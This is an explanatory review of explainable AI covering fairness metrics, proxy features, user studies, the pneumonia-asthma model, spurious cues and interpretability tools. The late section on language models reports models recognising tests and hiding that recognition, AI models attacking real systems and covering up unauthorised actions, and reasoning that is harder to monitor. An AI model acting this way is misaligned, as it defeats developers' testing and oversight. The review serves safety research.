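### Two measures of group fairness

Suppose a college uses a model to admit applicants who are likely to graduate. Let Ŷ = 1 mean that the college admits someone, Y = 1 that this person would graduate, and A the group they belong to. The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' admission rates:

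$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)$$

The equal opportunity gap compares only the people who would graduate:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=a) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=b)$$

With invented numbers, the two measures can give very different answers.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would graduate | 80 | 50 |
| Would graduate, and admitted | 72 | 45 |
| Would not graduate, but admitted | 4 | 10 |
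| All admitted | 76 | 55 |

The college admits 90% of the future graduates in each group, so the equal opportunity gap is zero, but the demographic parity gap is 21 percentage points. Among admitted students, 95% of those from group a would graduate, compared with only 82% of those from group b. Popoola and Sheppard recount in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) that satisfying several common measures at once is mathematically impossible when groups differ in how many people would succeed. The college therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters most.

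A local explanation doesn't show the demographic parity gap or the equal opportunity gap, because both compare rates across many people and a local explanation covers only one output. A rejected applicant's SHAP values might attribute −6 to her grades and −3 to her school, but they don't include how many other people the college rejected. The equal opportunity gap also depends on who would have graduated, and the model doesn't contain that information. Collecting everyone's explanations wouldn't help much, because anyone who knows each applicant's decision and group can calculate the demographic parity gap directly. A global explanation has a similar limitation, because it describes how the model treats each input but not how often members of each group have a given value.

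### From an explanation to a fairer model

Explanations are more likely to help with fairness indirectly. First, an explanation shows that the model relied on a protected trait, such as race or sex, or on an input that can serve as a proxy for the trait because the two are correlated. A person then judges that this reliance is wrong, and somebody corrects the model or overrules the decision.

*Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) describes how researchers applied LIME to models that predict whether young people convicted of a crime will reoffend. They found that the models relied largely on static variables wherever these were available. They concluded that the models were learning to be biased and identified a technique that might reduce the problem. The review treats such work as evidence that explainability strongly supports fairness.

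Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) are much more sceptical in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*. They sorted claims about explanations and fairness from 175 articles into seven types. The broadest was that explanations help achieve fairness. Five others were that explanations let people measure unfairness, find its sources, reduce it, judge whether a system is fair, or build their own idea of fairness into it. The last was that explanations make people feel that a system is fairer.

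Many of the claims that Deck and colleagues surveyed were vague about who would benefit and how. Others treated any use of a protected trait as unfair without giving a moral reason, or expected more from a method than it could deliver. Deck and colleagues searched the literature in 2022 and assessed arguments rather than testing methods, so they can't rule out that a newer method works better, but their objections apply to all three steps.

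### When the trait is missing but its proxies remain

A lender can easily keep sex out of every explanation by leaving it out of the model. Deck and colleagues point out that a low attribution for a protected trait is neither sufficient nor necessary for demographic parity, though some researchers have treated it as a guarantee.

Leaving sex out of a model doesn't ensure that it approves men and women at the same rate, because other inputs may contain much the same information. Suppose a lender's model ignores sex but rewards long, unbroken employment, and women in the data have more career breaks. The model could refuse many more women than men, while every woman's explanation cites her employment record and none cites her sex. A model can also use sex and still approve men and women at the same rate. If the groups differ in the other inputs, it may even need to use sex to do so.

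Inputs that act as proxies for sex or race are common. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) predicted people's sex or race from the other inputs clearly better than chance in all four datasets they tested, which covered incomes, bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) presents the discovery of hidden correlations between protected traits and other inputs as what explanation methods can contribute. However, LIME and SHAP as usually run don't take correlations into account. The version of SHAP that fills in likely values does, so it might attribute part of a prediction to sex even if the model doesn't use it. That could alert an auditor to a proxy, but it wouldn't show whether the model uses sex itself or career breaks. Trying to predict the trait from the other inputs,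 as Balagopalan and colleagues did, is a more direct check. It doesn't require explaining the lender's model, but the lender needs to know its applicants' sex.

All this assumes that the lender wants to find the problem. If it doesn't, it can choose or design explanations that hide the problem, which a later section covers.

### Judging whether the difference is wrong

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) tested how people respond when an explanation reveals that race affected a decision. They recruited 160 crowdworkers in the United States and showed them predictions of whether defendants would reoffend. The predictions came from a logistic regression that the researchers trained on public data about COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in US courts. Race was one of the regression's five inputs.

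Half the participants saw a model trained on the raw data, and the other half saw one trained on data that the researchers had adjusted to reduce racial bias. The adjustment cut the model's weight on race from 0.177 to −0.036 and left accuracy at about 67%. Each participant judged six defendants. For two of them, changing only the defendant's race would have reversed the raw-data model's prediction. After seeing one of four styles of explanation, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the software had made the prediction fairly.

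| Style | What participants saw | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | How strongly each feature counts for or against, in plus and minus signs | Global |
| Demographic | For each feature value, the share of people in the training data with the predicted outcome | Global |
| Sensitivity | Changes to this defendant's features that would reverse the prediction | Local |
| Case-based | How many identical past defendants had the predicted outcome, or the most similar case | Local |

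Participants gave lower ratings to the raw-data model and to predictions that depended on race. Local explanations led them to distinguish more sharply between the race-dependent predictions and the rest, but the evidence is uneven. The difference between the sensitivity and influence styles was statistically significant (p = 0.02), while two other comparisons between local and global styles fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). Case-based explanations seemed the least fair overall. One participant objected that the software had compared a defendant with only 22 identical people, barely half of whom reoffended.

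Participants' fairness ratings depended strongly on their existing views about using race to predict crime. About a third (33.1%) considered it fair or neutral, and they didn't rate the raw-data model as less fair than the adjusted one. A sensitivity explanation that named race lowered ratings only among people who already objected to using it. The researchers had expected this style to be the best at exposing the biased model, but they found evidence of that only when their analysis accounted for views on race (p = 0.03, compared with p = 0.66 before).

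So the same explanation can lead one person to object and another to see no problem. The task was also easier than it often is in practice, because race was an explicit input and the sensitivity explanations mentioned it. If the model had used only proxies, these explanations would not have mentioned race.

In *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*, Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2021) set a harder task by not pointing out the problem to participants. They gave 388 people 20 minutes with an interactive tool that explained a loan model's decisions on 300 applications. The model approved foreigners at 0.718 times the rate for citizens, below the 0.8 that the researchers take from US law as the threshold for discrimination. Participants could filter applications by nationality, compare similar applicants and suggest different weights.

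Many participants reported that they couldn't find any systematic errors, although most had some background in programming, AI or statistics. On average, participants marked about 28 applications as fair and 7 as unfair. When explaining their judgments of fairness, 26% mentioned whether applicants could afford the loan, and only 16% mentioned equality of opportunity. A table of approval rates by nationality would have shown the disparity immediately.

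People who notice that a model uses a protected trait would sometimes be wrong to object. Deck and colleagues give the example of standardised tests for college. Students with money can pay for training and retake the exam, so the same score may predict different results in different groups. A model that knows a student's group can allow for this, and may be both more accurate and fairer to disadvantaged students. An explanation can show that the model uses group membership, but people need to know about the exam to judge whether it should.

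Perceived fairness can also rise for poor reasons. Studies in the same survey found that people judge a decision's fairness mostly by whether it favors them, and that explanations can increase trust even in a system already presented as unfair. Deck and colleagues argue that explanations should aim for accurate perceptions of fairness, which would mean lower ratings for unfair systems.

### Correcting the model or the decision

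The most obvious correction is to remove the trait people object to, and several methods do this automatically once LIME detects that a model relies on it. But proxies for it remain, and removing the trait may make the model less fair. Without group membership, a model of test scores has to apply one pattern to everyone, usually the one that fits the majority.

*Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?* (2021) evaluated several explanation tools and found them lacking for analysing fairness, although useful for other kinds of analysis. The evaluation is five years old and covered only a few tools.

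An organisation could rely on its staff to notice and overrule biased advice instead of changing the model. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, November 2026) reported an experiment on this. Forty-eight non-experts in the United States decided whether to grant parole to a series of convicted people, whose profiles the researchers had balanced by race and sex. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with advice from an AI system, and some with both advice and a chart of the system's supposed ethnic bias.

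For each participant, the researchers calculated the gap between accuracy on black candidates and accuracy on white candidates, regardless of which was higher. The average gap was 26.6 percentage points for people working alone, 16.7 with advice, and 11.1 with both advice and the chart. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. The researchers conclude that the explanations made decisions fairer.

Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart, and smaller samples produce larger gaps by chance. Someone who was right 60% of the time for both groups would show an average gap of about 27 points with 4 decisions per group, 19 with 8 and 14 with 16. The reported gaps follow almost the same pattern. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and found no significant effect from the unequal numbers, but that result is hard to reconcile with this arithmetic. The improvement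 may therefore be an artefact of the design.

The experiment also couldn't show whether people detect real bias, because both the advice and the charts were artificial. The share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45% to 63%, but this result also rests on very few denials per person in the first condition. A better test would give every condition the same number of decisions and use a model with a known bias.

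### Explanations that are worse for some groups

An explanation could also be less accurate for women than for men, even if the model treats them equally. Balagopalan and colleagues looked for such differences in their four datasets. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each and explained both with LIME, SHAP and two kinds of simple global model. They measured faithfulness, which they call fidelity, partly by how often the explanation model's prediction matches the original model's.

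Some of the gaps in faithfulness were large. When LIME explained the neural network trained on bar exam data, faithfulness for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 percentage points below average. On the income data, it differed by 20.6 points between men and women. On the reoffending data, no gap exceeded 2.4 points. SHAP had no gap when it used every input, because the amounts it assigns to the inputs then add up to the model's output, but gaps appeared when the researchers limited it to fewer inputs. This could matter in practice because people often prefer short explanations, which use fewer inputs.

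These gaps can mislead anyone who uses a simple global model to check a complicated one for bias. Let B be the original model's decision and E the explanation model's. For each person, E = B + (E − B), where the last part is the error in the explanation. Averaging over each group and subtracting one group from the other gives:

$$\text{gap}_E - \text{gap}_B = \text{mean error}_a - \text{mean error}_b$$

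Suppose the original model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, a demographic parity gap of 20 points, while the explanation model approves 55% and 50%, a gap of 5 points. The explanation model's mean errors are −5 points for men and +10 points for women, so the apparent gap is 15 points smaller than the real one. An auditor who looked only at the explanation would consider the system much fairer than it is.

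Training the explanation models to perform better on hard or under-represented cases reduced some gaps but didn't eliminate them. Balagopalan and colleagues also simulated a law school admissions officer, and found that larger gaps in faithfulness led to larger gaps in accuracy between decisions about men and decisions about women. The simulation is weak evidence, because its assumptions about how explanations influence people came from studies of a different task.

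Organisations now also use large language models to turn SHAP values into letters that ordinary people can read, and this step can itself introduce differences in treatment. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) tested how five language models explained unfavourable decisions about credit, promotion, schooling and law school admission, using 100 people from each of four datasets. The decision models didn't use protected traits, but the researchers sometimes told the language models a person's traits, sometimes withheld them and sometimes swapped them.

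Some differences came from errors about particular inputs. In the promotion data, having one to five years of experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini, a small and older model, described it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had that much experience, so the letters correctly told only 37% of women whether the most important input counted for or against them, compared with 70% of men. Withholding employees' gender doesn't prevent this kind of error, because gender didn't cause it. The two most faithful language models in the study showed no such differences between groups.

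Other differences did come from the trait itself, even in better models. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 knew applicants' race, it assured 38% of non-white law school applicants that race and gender had played no part in the decision, compared with 12% of white applicants. The letters had a limit of 250 words, so these assurances left less room for explanation. Letters to non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the inputs outside the three most important, compared with 28.0% when the model didn't know their race. Withholding the trait mostly solved this problem.

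Popoola and Sheppard, who surveyed more than 300 publications, argue that the fairness of explanations should be a research subject of its own. They propose that people who share the same relevant features should get the same distribution of explanations whatever their group:

$$P(E \mid X_{\text{rel}}=x, A=a) = P(E \mid X_{\text{rel}}=x, A=b)$$

Here E is the explanation and X_rel is the set of features relevant to the task. Popoola and Sheppard imagine two loan applicants who differ only in the group they belong to. The lender approves both, but the model penalises one more for debt and rewards the other more for income. They call this procedural bias, and someone looking only at approval rates could easily miss it.

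Their condition is useful for finding such cases, but someone must still make the moral judgement about which features are relevant. It would also count against a college model that reads test scores differently for students who couldn't afford training, which Deck and colleagues think may be fairer. Popoola and Sheppard themselves maintain that post-hoc methods can never certify that a model's reasoning is fair, because doing so requires assumptions about cause and effect that the data can't supply. They add that some groups may find even identical explanations harder to understand or act on, and that no existing measure captures this.

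### Finding the source of a known disparity

The best reply to these objections is that statistics can detect unfairness, so explanations only need to help locate its source. Nakao and colleagues, for example, trained a loan model on past decisions in which the approval rate for foreigners was 0.854 times the rate for citizens. In the model's decisions, the ratio was 0.718, so much of the disparity arose in training. An explanation might identify the inputs responsible, which the two ratios don't show.

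Daish and colleagues describe one way to find out, although they didn't apply it to a real model. Start with the gap between two groups, S, which can be the equal opportunity gap or another measure. Then shuffle the values of one input, j, randomly among all the people in the data, so that it no longer carries any information about them, and measure the gap again. Repeat this K times and subtract the average from the original gap:

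$$i_j = S - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} S_{kj}$$

S_kj is the gap after the kth shuffle of input j, and i_j is the part of the gap that depends on this input. Suppose a lender's gap is 20 points. If shuffling postcodes reduces it to 8 on average, postcodes account for 12 points. If shuffling incomes reduces it to 15, incomes account for 5. Unlike a local explanation, this calculation uses the decisions about everyone and their group membership, so it is relevant to group fairness.

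The amounts needn't add up to the whole gap, and they can be misleading when inputs overlap. If house prices carry much the same information as postcodes, shuffling either one alone may barely change the gap. The method also covers only the model's inputs, so it can't reveal whether past loan officers recorded foreigners' incomes carelessly, or whether a difference in income between groups results from discrimination.

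Even so, this use of explanations is more realistic than expecting each applicant to discover discrimination from a refusal letter. A developer who learns that postcodes account for most of the gap can retrain the model without them, then measure how much the gap shrinks and how much accuracy the model loses.

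## Technical performance: finding and fixing a model's errors

Developers also use explanations to look for ordinary mistakes so they can improve a system's technical performance. Technical performance is how well the system does its task, such as predicting who will repay a loan or which patients are seriously ill.

Developers want to know why a model makes mistakes so they can correct it. People who rely on its output at work, such as doctors, usually can't change the model and have to decide whether to follow it in a given case. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) describes how much the needs of these two groups differ. An engineer can work from partial, technical information because they can investigate further with experiments. A doctor whose software warns of possible heart failure wants the relevant factors in order of importance, a comparison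 with other patients, and some idea of how changes in certain factors would affect the prognosis.

### Good scores for bad reasons

Developers usually test a model on data held back from training. This catches many errors, but it can miss a model's reliance on a misleading cue, an input that correlates with the right answer in the data but has no meaningful connection to it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, cite a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on which type of scanner had taken the X-ray.

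Suppose a hospital takes 500 X-rays with a scanner in its emergency department and 500 with another in its outpatient clinic. Fractures appear in 80% of the emergency images and 10% of the clinic images. A model that answered "fracture" for every emergency image and "no fracture" for every clinic image would be right 85% of the time without using any information about bones. It would do just as well on images held back for testing, because they come from the same two scanners. At a hospital with only one scanner, it would give every patient the same answer.

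### The pneumonia model

The best-known case of this kind of problem comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. Verma and Gill's (2021) summary of the case gives an AUC of 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression, where 0.5 would be no better than chance. On another dataset the difference was only about 0.02. Yet the researchers judged the neural network too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression.

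Their reason came from another model, according to Caruana (2017), a Microsoft researcher who worked on the project. The team had also tried a method that learns readable rules, and one rule it learned was that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider such patients to be at very high risk, but the pattern in the data was real. People with asthma tended to seek care sooner, and hospitals treated them aggressively, often in intensive care, which brought their death rate below that of other patients.

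Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. Of those with asthma, 20% would die with ordinary care, but intensive care reduces this to 6%. The records contain only the 6% death rate, so an accurate model will rate patients with asthma as safer than the rest. If a hospital used that model to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma would lose the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

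Testing the model on held-back records would not have exposed the problem, because those patients had also received intensive care. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) calls the original model correct for actuarial use but in need of repair before anyone bases treatment on it. The model predicts how patients fare under the usual care, which is what an insurer wants to know, but a hospital has to decide who gets that care.

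The team could have removed the asthma effect from the neural network, but Caruana worried that it might have learned other bad patterns that the rules had missed. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk on this research, a newer interpretable model revealed similar patterns for patients with a history of chest pain or heart disease. The researchers believe the old neural network had learned these too.

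The newer model was a generalised additive model, or GAM, the family that includes explainable boosting machines. Each input has its own curve, so developers can see and change what that input contributes. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes a repair to a GAM for pneumonia risk. The researchers removed the effect of asthma so that it no longer lowered the predicted risk. They considered this edit conservative, since asthma arguably should raise the risk. They also smoothed out a sudden rise in predicted risk between the ages of 81 and 87, but warned that only causal experiments and analysis could establish the true effect of age.

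The readable models helped people find the error, but only because somebody already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. That knowledge wasn't enough to work out exactly what number should replace the wrong one.

### Do interpretable models have to be less accurate?

The pneumonia researchers gave up some accuracy for a model they could check. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Koch and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a trade-off that machine learning often requires. Rudin thinks people are too quick to assume this trade-off. Rudin points to the small differences in accuracy on many structured datasets and also makes two more general arguments.

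Interpretability may increase accuracy in the end, because building a model takes several rounds of work. Developers who can see what the first version learned can correct the data, choose better inputs and train a better second version. Also, for many datasets, a large number of models predict about equally well. If that set is large enough, it probably contains at least one model that people can understand.

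The argument from many models is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that a simple, accurate model exists for a given problem, or that developers can find it in a reasonable time. The evidence is mixed but mostly supports Rudin. The AAAS abstract reports that the newer GAMs appear to be as accurate as neural networks on healthcare problems, so the 1990s sacrifice of accuracy might be unnecessary today. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) cites four empirical studies that found no clear inverse relation between explainability and accuracy. But Baesens and colleagues found real gaps between logistic regression and newer methods on some credit data. It makes sense for developers to try several interpretable models and measure how much accuracy, if any, they lose.

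This advice works best for data in tables, where each input means something on its own. A single pixel in an X-ray means very little, and nobody has a readable formula that can do what a large language model does. Gilpin and colleagues agree that an interpretable model is preferable, all else being equal, but say it isn't feasible to replace the opaque parts of a self-driving car with one. In areas like these, developers have to examine an opaque model instead.

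### Can explanations reveal a cue that nobody suspects?

In a well-known demonstration, researchers used LIME to show that an image classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Researchers have often tested explanation methods this way, on flaws they already knew about. A developer with a new model doesn't know which flaws to look for, and Adebayo and colleagues set out to test explanation methods in that situation.

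The researchers trained image models on three tasks: estimating the age of hand bones from X-rays, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and identifying dog breeds. To create models with a known flaw, they added a cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of a single class. They then added the cue to images that a model had assigned to other classes, and measured how often the model switched to the class linked with the cue. If it switched more than 85% of the time, they considered the model faulty. If it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue and class, they considered it normal.

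They tested three types of explanation. Feature attribution gives a heatmap of the pixels that mattered most. Concept activation measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has to specify, such as "stripes". Training point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

When the researchers knew about a visible cue and tested for it, heatmaps usually highlighted it. The faulty bone-age model's heatmaps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal heatmap that highlighted only the tag, depending on the attribution method. Identical images would score 1, and Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity. The blurred background was hard to detect even when the researchers knew about it.

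The heatmaps also produced false alarms. When a normal model received an image with a tag, its heatmap still resembled the tag-only ideal, with scores from 0.46 to 0.61. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could easily conclude that the model relied on it when it didn't.

To simulate an unknown cue, Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps of faulty and normal models on images without the cue. They conclude that the heatmaps would not alert a developer to the problem. The results for the tag are less clear than this conclusion suggests. For bone age, the similarity scores for three of the four attribution methods were only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the researchers' own rule of thumb, so the two models' heatmaps did differ. But a developer normally has only one model, without a normal version to compare it to.

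A study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, gives more direct evidence. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only some of them about possible misleading cues.

| Median rating | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
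|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| No explanation | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the group that had both a warning and concept activation rejected the faulty model. Explanations were of some use to people without a warning, whose median rating for the faulty model was 3 rather than 4. That rating only indicates hesitation, though, and people who saw influential training images were just as hesitant about the normal model.

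*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. It proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation method, based on how explanations of models with a misleading cue differ from explanations of models without one. A good score would mean that the explanations contain relevant information, but a person looking at one model might still not notice anything wrong.

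Nobody in the pneumonia case had suspected asthma either, but the rule included it by name, and anyone with medical knowledge could see that the direction of its effect was wrong. A heatmap, by contrast, shows where the model's output is sensitive, and the viewer must still work out what is there and whether it should matter.

### Looking inside language models

Developers can study a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its output. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network meant to split these numbers into features that each correspond to a recognisable concept.

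In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) tested whether seeing a language model's internal features helps an auditor detect a problem in its training data. They trained one model on online comments that included toxic ones and another on comments without them. The auditor saw an input and the most important internal features, and had to judge whether the model had been trained on toxic comments. The auditor's accuracy didn't improve with one or two features. It rose by 2 percentage points with three features and 4 points with five.

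Three features already contained nearly all the information needed for the best possible performance, so the auditor failed to use most of that information. The auditor was a language model, Qwen3-14B, and people might do better or worse. It also only had to choose between two specified possibilities, which is easier than searching for an unknown fault.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) came closer to an open search. The method, developed at the AI company Anthropic, trains two copies of the model being studied. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the activation. It doesn't directly reward descriptions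 for being clear or true, although they became more informative during training in the researchers' tests.

Anthropic used the method to audit its Claude Opus 4.6 model before release. In some cases the descriptions indicated that the model had recognised a situation as a test, although it hadn't written this anywhere. Developers need to know this because a model that can recognise tests may behave differently in ordinary use, which would make its test results misleading. The researchers also gave the method to AI agents to investigate a model that had been trained to misbehave. These agents did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. This is good evidence that studying a model's internals can help investigators find faults they don't know about in advance, though researchers had planted this one.

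In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explained why Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its original aim of fully understanding how neural networks work. It says the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating a model's activations into text has proved more practical than fully explaining its mechanisms, which has been difficult. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

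Lindsey also describes a growing need for this kind of work. AI models, including Anthropic's, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and investigators want to know what led to this. Developers could once learn a lot from the reasoning a model writes out before answering. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

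Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring progress by experiment.

The original aim may still be achievable, according to *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire. Many researchers came to believe that networks store unrelated concepts in the same neurons, partly because a famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues that they misread this evidence, and that most of the confusion in that early model came from flaws in its design and from weak tools. With ordinary improvements to the design, the essay reports, 99–100% of the neurons in the model's last layer are easy to interpret.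 Cammarata also says that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, but presents the essay as a working hypothesis. If it is right, developers could study a network directly, without training a second one to untangle it, though they would still have to work out which of the network's many mechanisms caused a particular error.

### What an explanation is worth to someone making a decision

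An explanation of a model is useful to a doctor if it leads to better decisions, even if it doesn't cover everything about the model. Guo and colleagues use decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, to measure this benefit.

They compare people with an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how the available information relates to the truth and always picks the action with the highest expected payoff. Let R_X be this reasoner's average payoff when it sees all the information about each case, and R_∅ its average payoff when it knows only how common each outcome is. R_A is its average payoff when all it sees about each case is what a person decided without the explanation. Finally, B and B₀ are the average payoffs that people actually achieve with and without the explanation. An explanation then has three values:

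$$\text{theoretic} = R_X - R_\varnothing \qquad \text{human-complementary} = R_X - R_A \qquad \text{behavioural} = B - B_0$$

The theoretic value is the most anyone could gain by using the information about individual cases. The human-complementary value is the part of this gain that people's own decisions don't already capture. The behavioural value is how much the explanation improves people's decisions in practice.

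Guo and colleagues use the example of a doctor deciding whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease is worth 1, an unnecessary biopsy is worth 0, and no biopsy is worth 0.5. As an invented illustration, suppose 40% of patients have the disease, and scans divide them into two equal groups, a high-risk group in which 70% are ill and a low-risk group in which 10% are. The doctor has no other information about who is ill.

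| Who decides | Who gets a biopsy | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal reasoner without the scans | Nobody | 0.50 |
| Doctors without the explanation | 80% of the high-risk group, 20% of the low-risk group | 0.54 |
| Doctors with the explanation | 90% of the high-risk group, 10% of the low-risk group | 0.57 |
| Ideal reasoner with the scans | All of the high-risk group, none of the low-risk group | 0.60 |

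The theoretic value is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. An ideal reasoner who saw only the doctors' decisions could do no better than follow them, so R_A is 0.54 and the human-complementary value is 0.60 − 0.54 = 0.06. The behavioural value is 0.57 − 0.54 = 0.03, so this explanation achieves half of the possible improvement. If the doctors had already chosen perfectly, no explanation could have helped them, however faithful it was to the model.

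Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation can't help an ideal reasoner who already has the case information and the model's prediction, because the explanation is computed from those two things and so contains nothing more about the patient. Explanations can still help people, because people don't notice or use everything in front of them. Anyone who expects an explanation to help should therefore be able to say what people are missing.

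On real hospital data with the same payoffs, the theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the payoff without case information, so there was room for improvement. But LIME, SHAP and two kinds of explanation based on similar patients contained little of that information by themselves and added little to what the human decisions already conveyed, though the similar patients were more informative than LIME or SHAP. The test used a set of rules applied to radiologists' reports in place of doctors' decisions.

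### Do people decide better with explanations?

Guo and colleagues then reanalysed two earlier experiments with real people. In one, participants had to spot fake hotel reviews. They weren't very good at this alone, which left a lot of room for improvement. Heatmaps that highlighted important words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and similar example reviews raised it by 8. However, heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlap. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from something other than the explanations' content, perhaps because participants read more carefully.

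In the other experiment, participants judged whether product reviews were positive. None of the four types of explanation raised accuracy by more than about 1 point, and one lowered it by 2 points on beer reviews. Participants had already worked out for themselves almost everything the explanations contained. Guo and colleagues suggest testing people without explanations first, which could have predicted this result before the full study.

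The wider evidence is also discouraging. A meta-analysis that Guo and colleagues cite covered 370 results on AI-assisted decisions, about half of which involved an explanation, and found that explanations did not significantly improve the quality of decisions. This average may hide tasks where explanations do help, as they did with fake hotel reviews, but it gives little reason to assume that they will.

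### Is testing enough?

If explanations improve decisions so little, it may be better to test a model thoroughly and use it without them. Buijsman sets out several versions of this view. London (2019) argues that medicine has often relied on treatments that work for reasons nobody understands, so it shouldn't hold AI to a higher standard. Choosing an explainable model over a more accurate one could leave some patients' diseases undiagnosed. Krishnan (2020) argues that a process's reliability is enough to justify believing its results, and that developers can detect discrimination from the pattern of outcomes.

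The pneumonia model is a problem for this view if "testing" means measuring accuracy on past records, because it would have passed. A defender can reply that the hospital should test the model's decisions instead, for example by running a trial in which the model decides who goes home. Such a trial would probably have revealed the danger, but only after patients with asthma had gone without treatment they needed, whereas reading a rule revealed it without putting anyone at risk.

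Durán and Jongsma (2021) have a stricter idea of reliability, which includes expert knowledge as well as test scores. It would exclude a system that predicts criminality from photographs of faces, however well it scored, because experts know that facial structure isn't a reliable sign of criminality. Experts can reject that system knowing only its inputs. But asthma is a reasonable input for a pneumonia model, so experts could object only once they had learned from an interpretable model that the pneumonia model treated asthma as lowering a patient's risk.

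Buijsman's main reply is that even a very accurate model doesn't guarantee good decisions, because a person usually makes the final decision in high-stakes settings. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues (2023), people judged hotel reviews with the help of an AI system that was right 86% of the time. Their accuracy was 53.9%, compared with 55.5% for people without help. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

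People can also rely on AI too much. Dell'Acqua (2022) asked 181 professional recruiters to evaluate 44 job candidates. Those given an 85% accurate system spent less time on the task and did worse than those given a 75% accurate one. Telling people how accurate a system is doesn't solve the problem. Participants in a study by Yin and colleagues (2019) agreed with a model 81% of the time when they believed it was 95% accurate, and still agreed 75% of the time when they believed it was 60% accurate.

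These experiments show that London is too quick to infer better outcomes for patients from accurate models. They don't show that explanations would solve this problem, and the meta-analysis gives reason to doubt it. A hospital could instead let the model decide alone, but the law often requires human oversight, and some errors appear only once a model is in use. For example, Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light.

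Buijsman accepts that current explanations usually aren't good enough to solve these problems, and recommends changing the model's role so that people can explain the final decision without referring to the opaque model, even if it helped them reach it. For instance, software could point out part of a scan, and a doctor could then examine it and give medical reasons for ordering a biopsy. This works when the doctor can confirm what the software found. But if the model correctly detects a disease that no doctor can see in the scan, following the recommendation could mean a missed diagnosis, the harm that London wanted to avoid.

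## Societal impact: effects beyond a single decision

An AI system's societal impact extends beyond the people it makes decisions about. If lenders deduct credit score points from everyone in a poor postcode, each refusal directly affects one applicant, but together the refusals may leave the area with fewer shops and jobs. That also hurts neighbours who never applied for a loan. More of these neighbours may then default on other debts, so the next model would deduct even more points.

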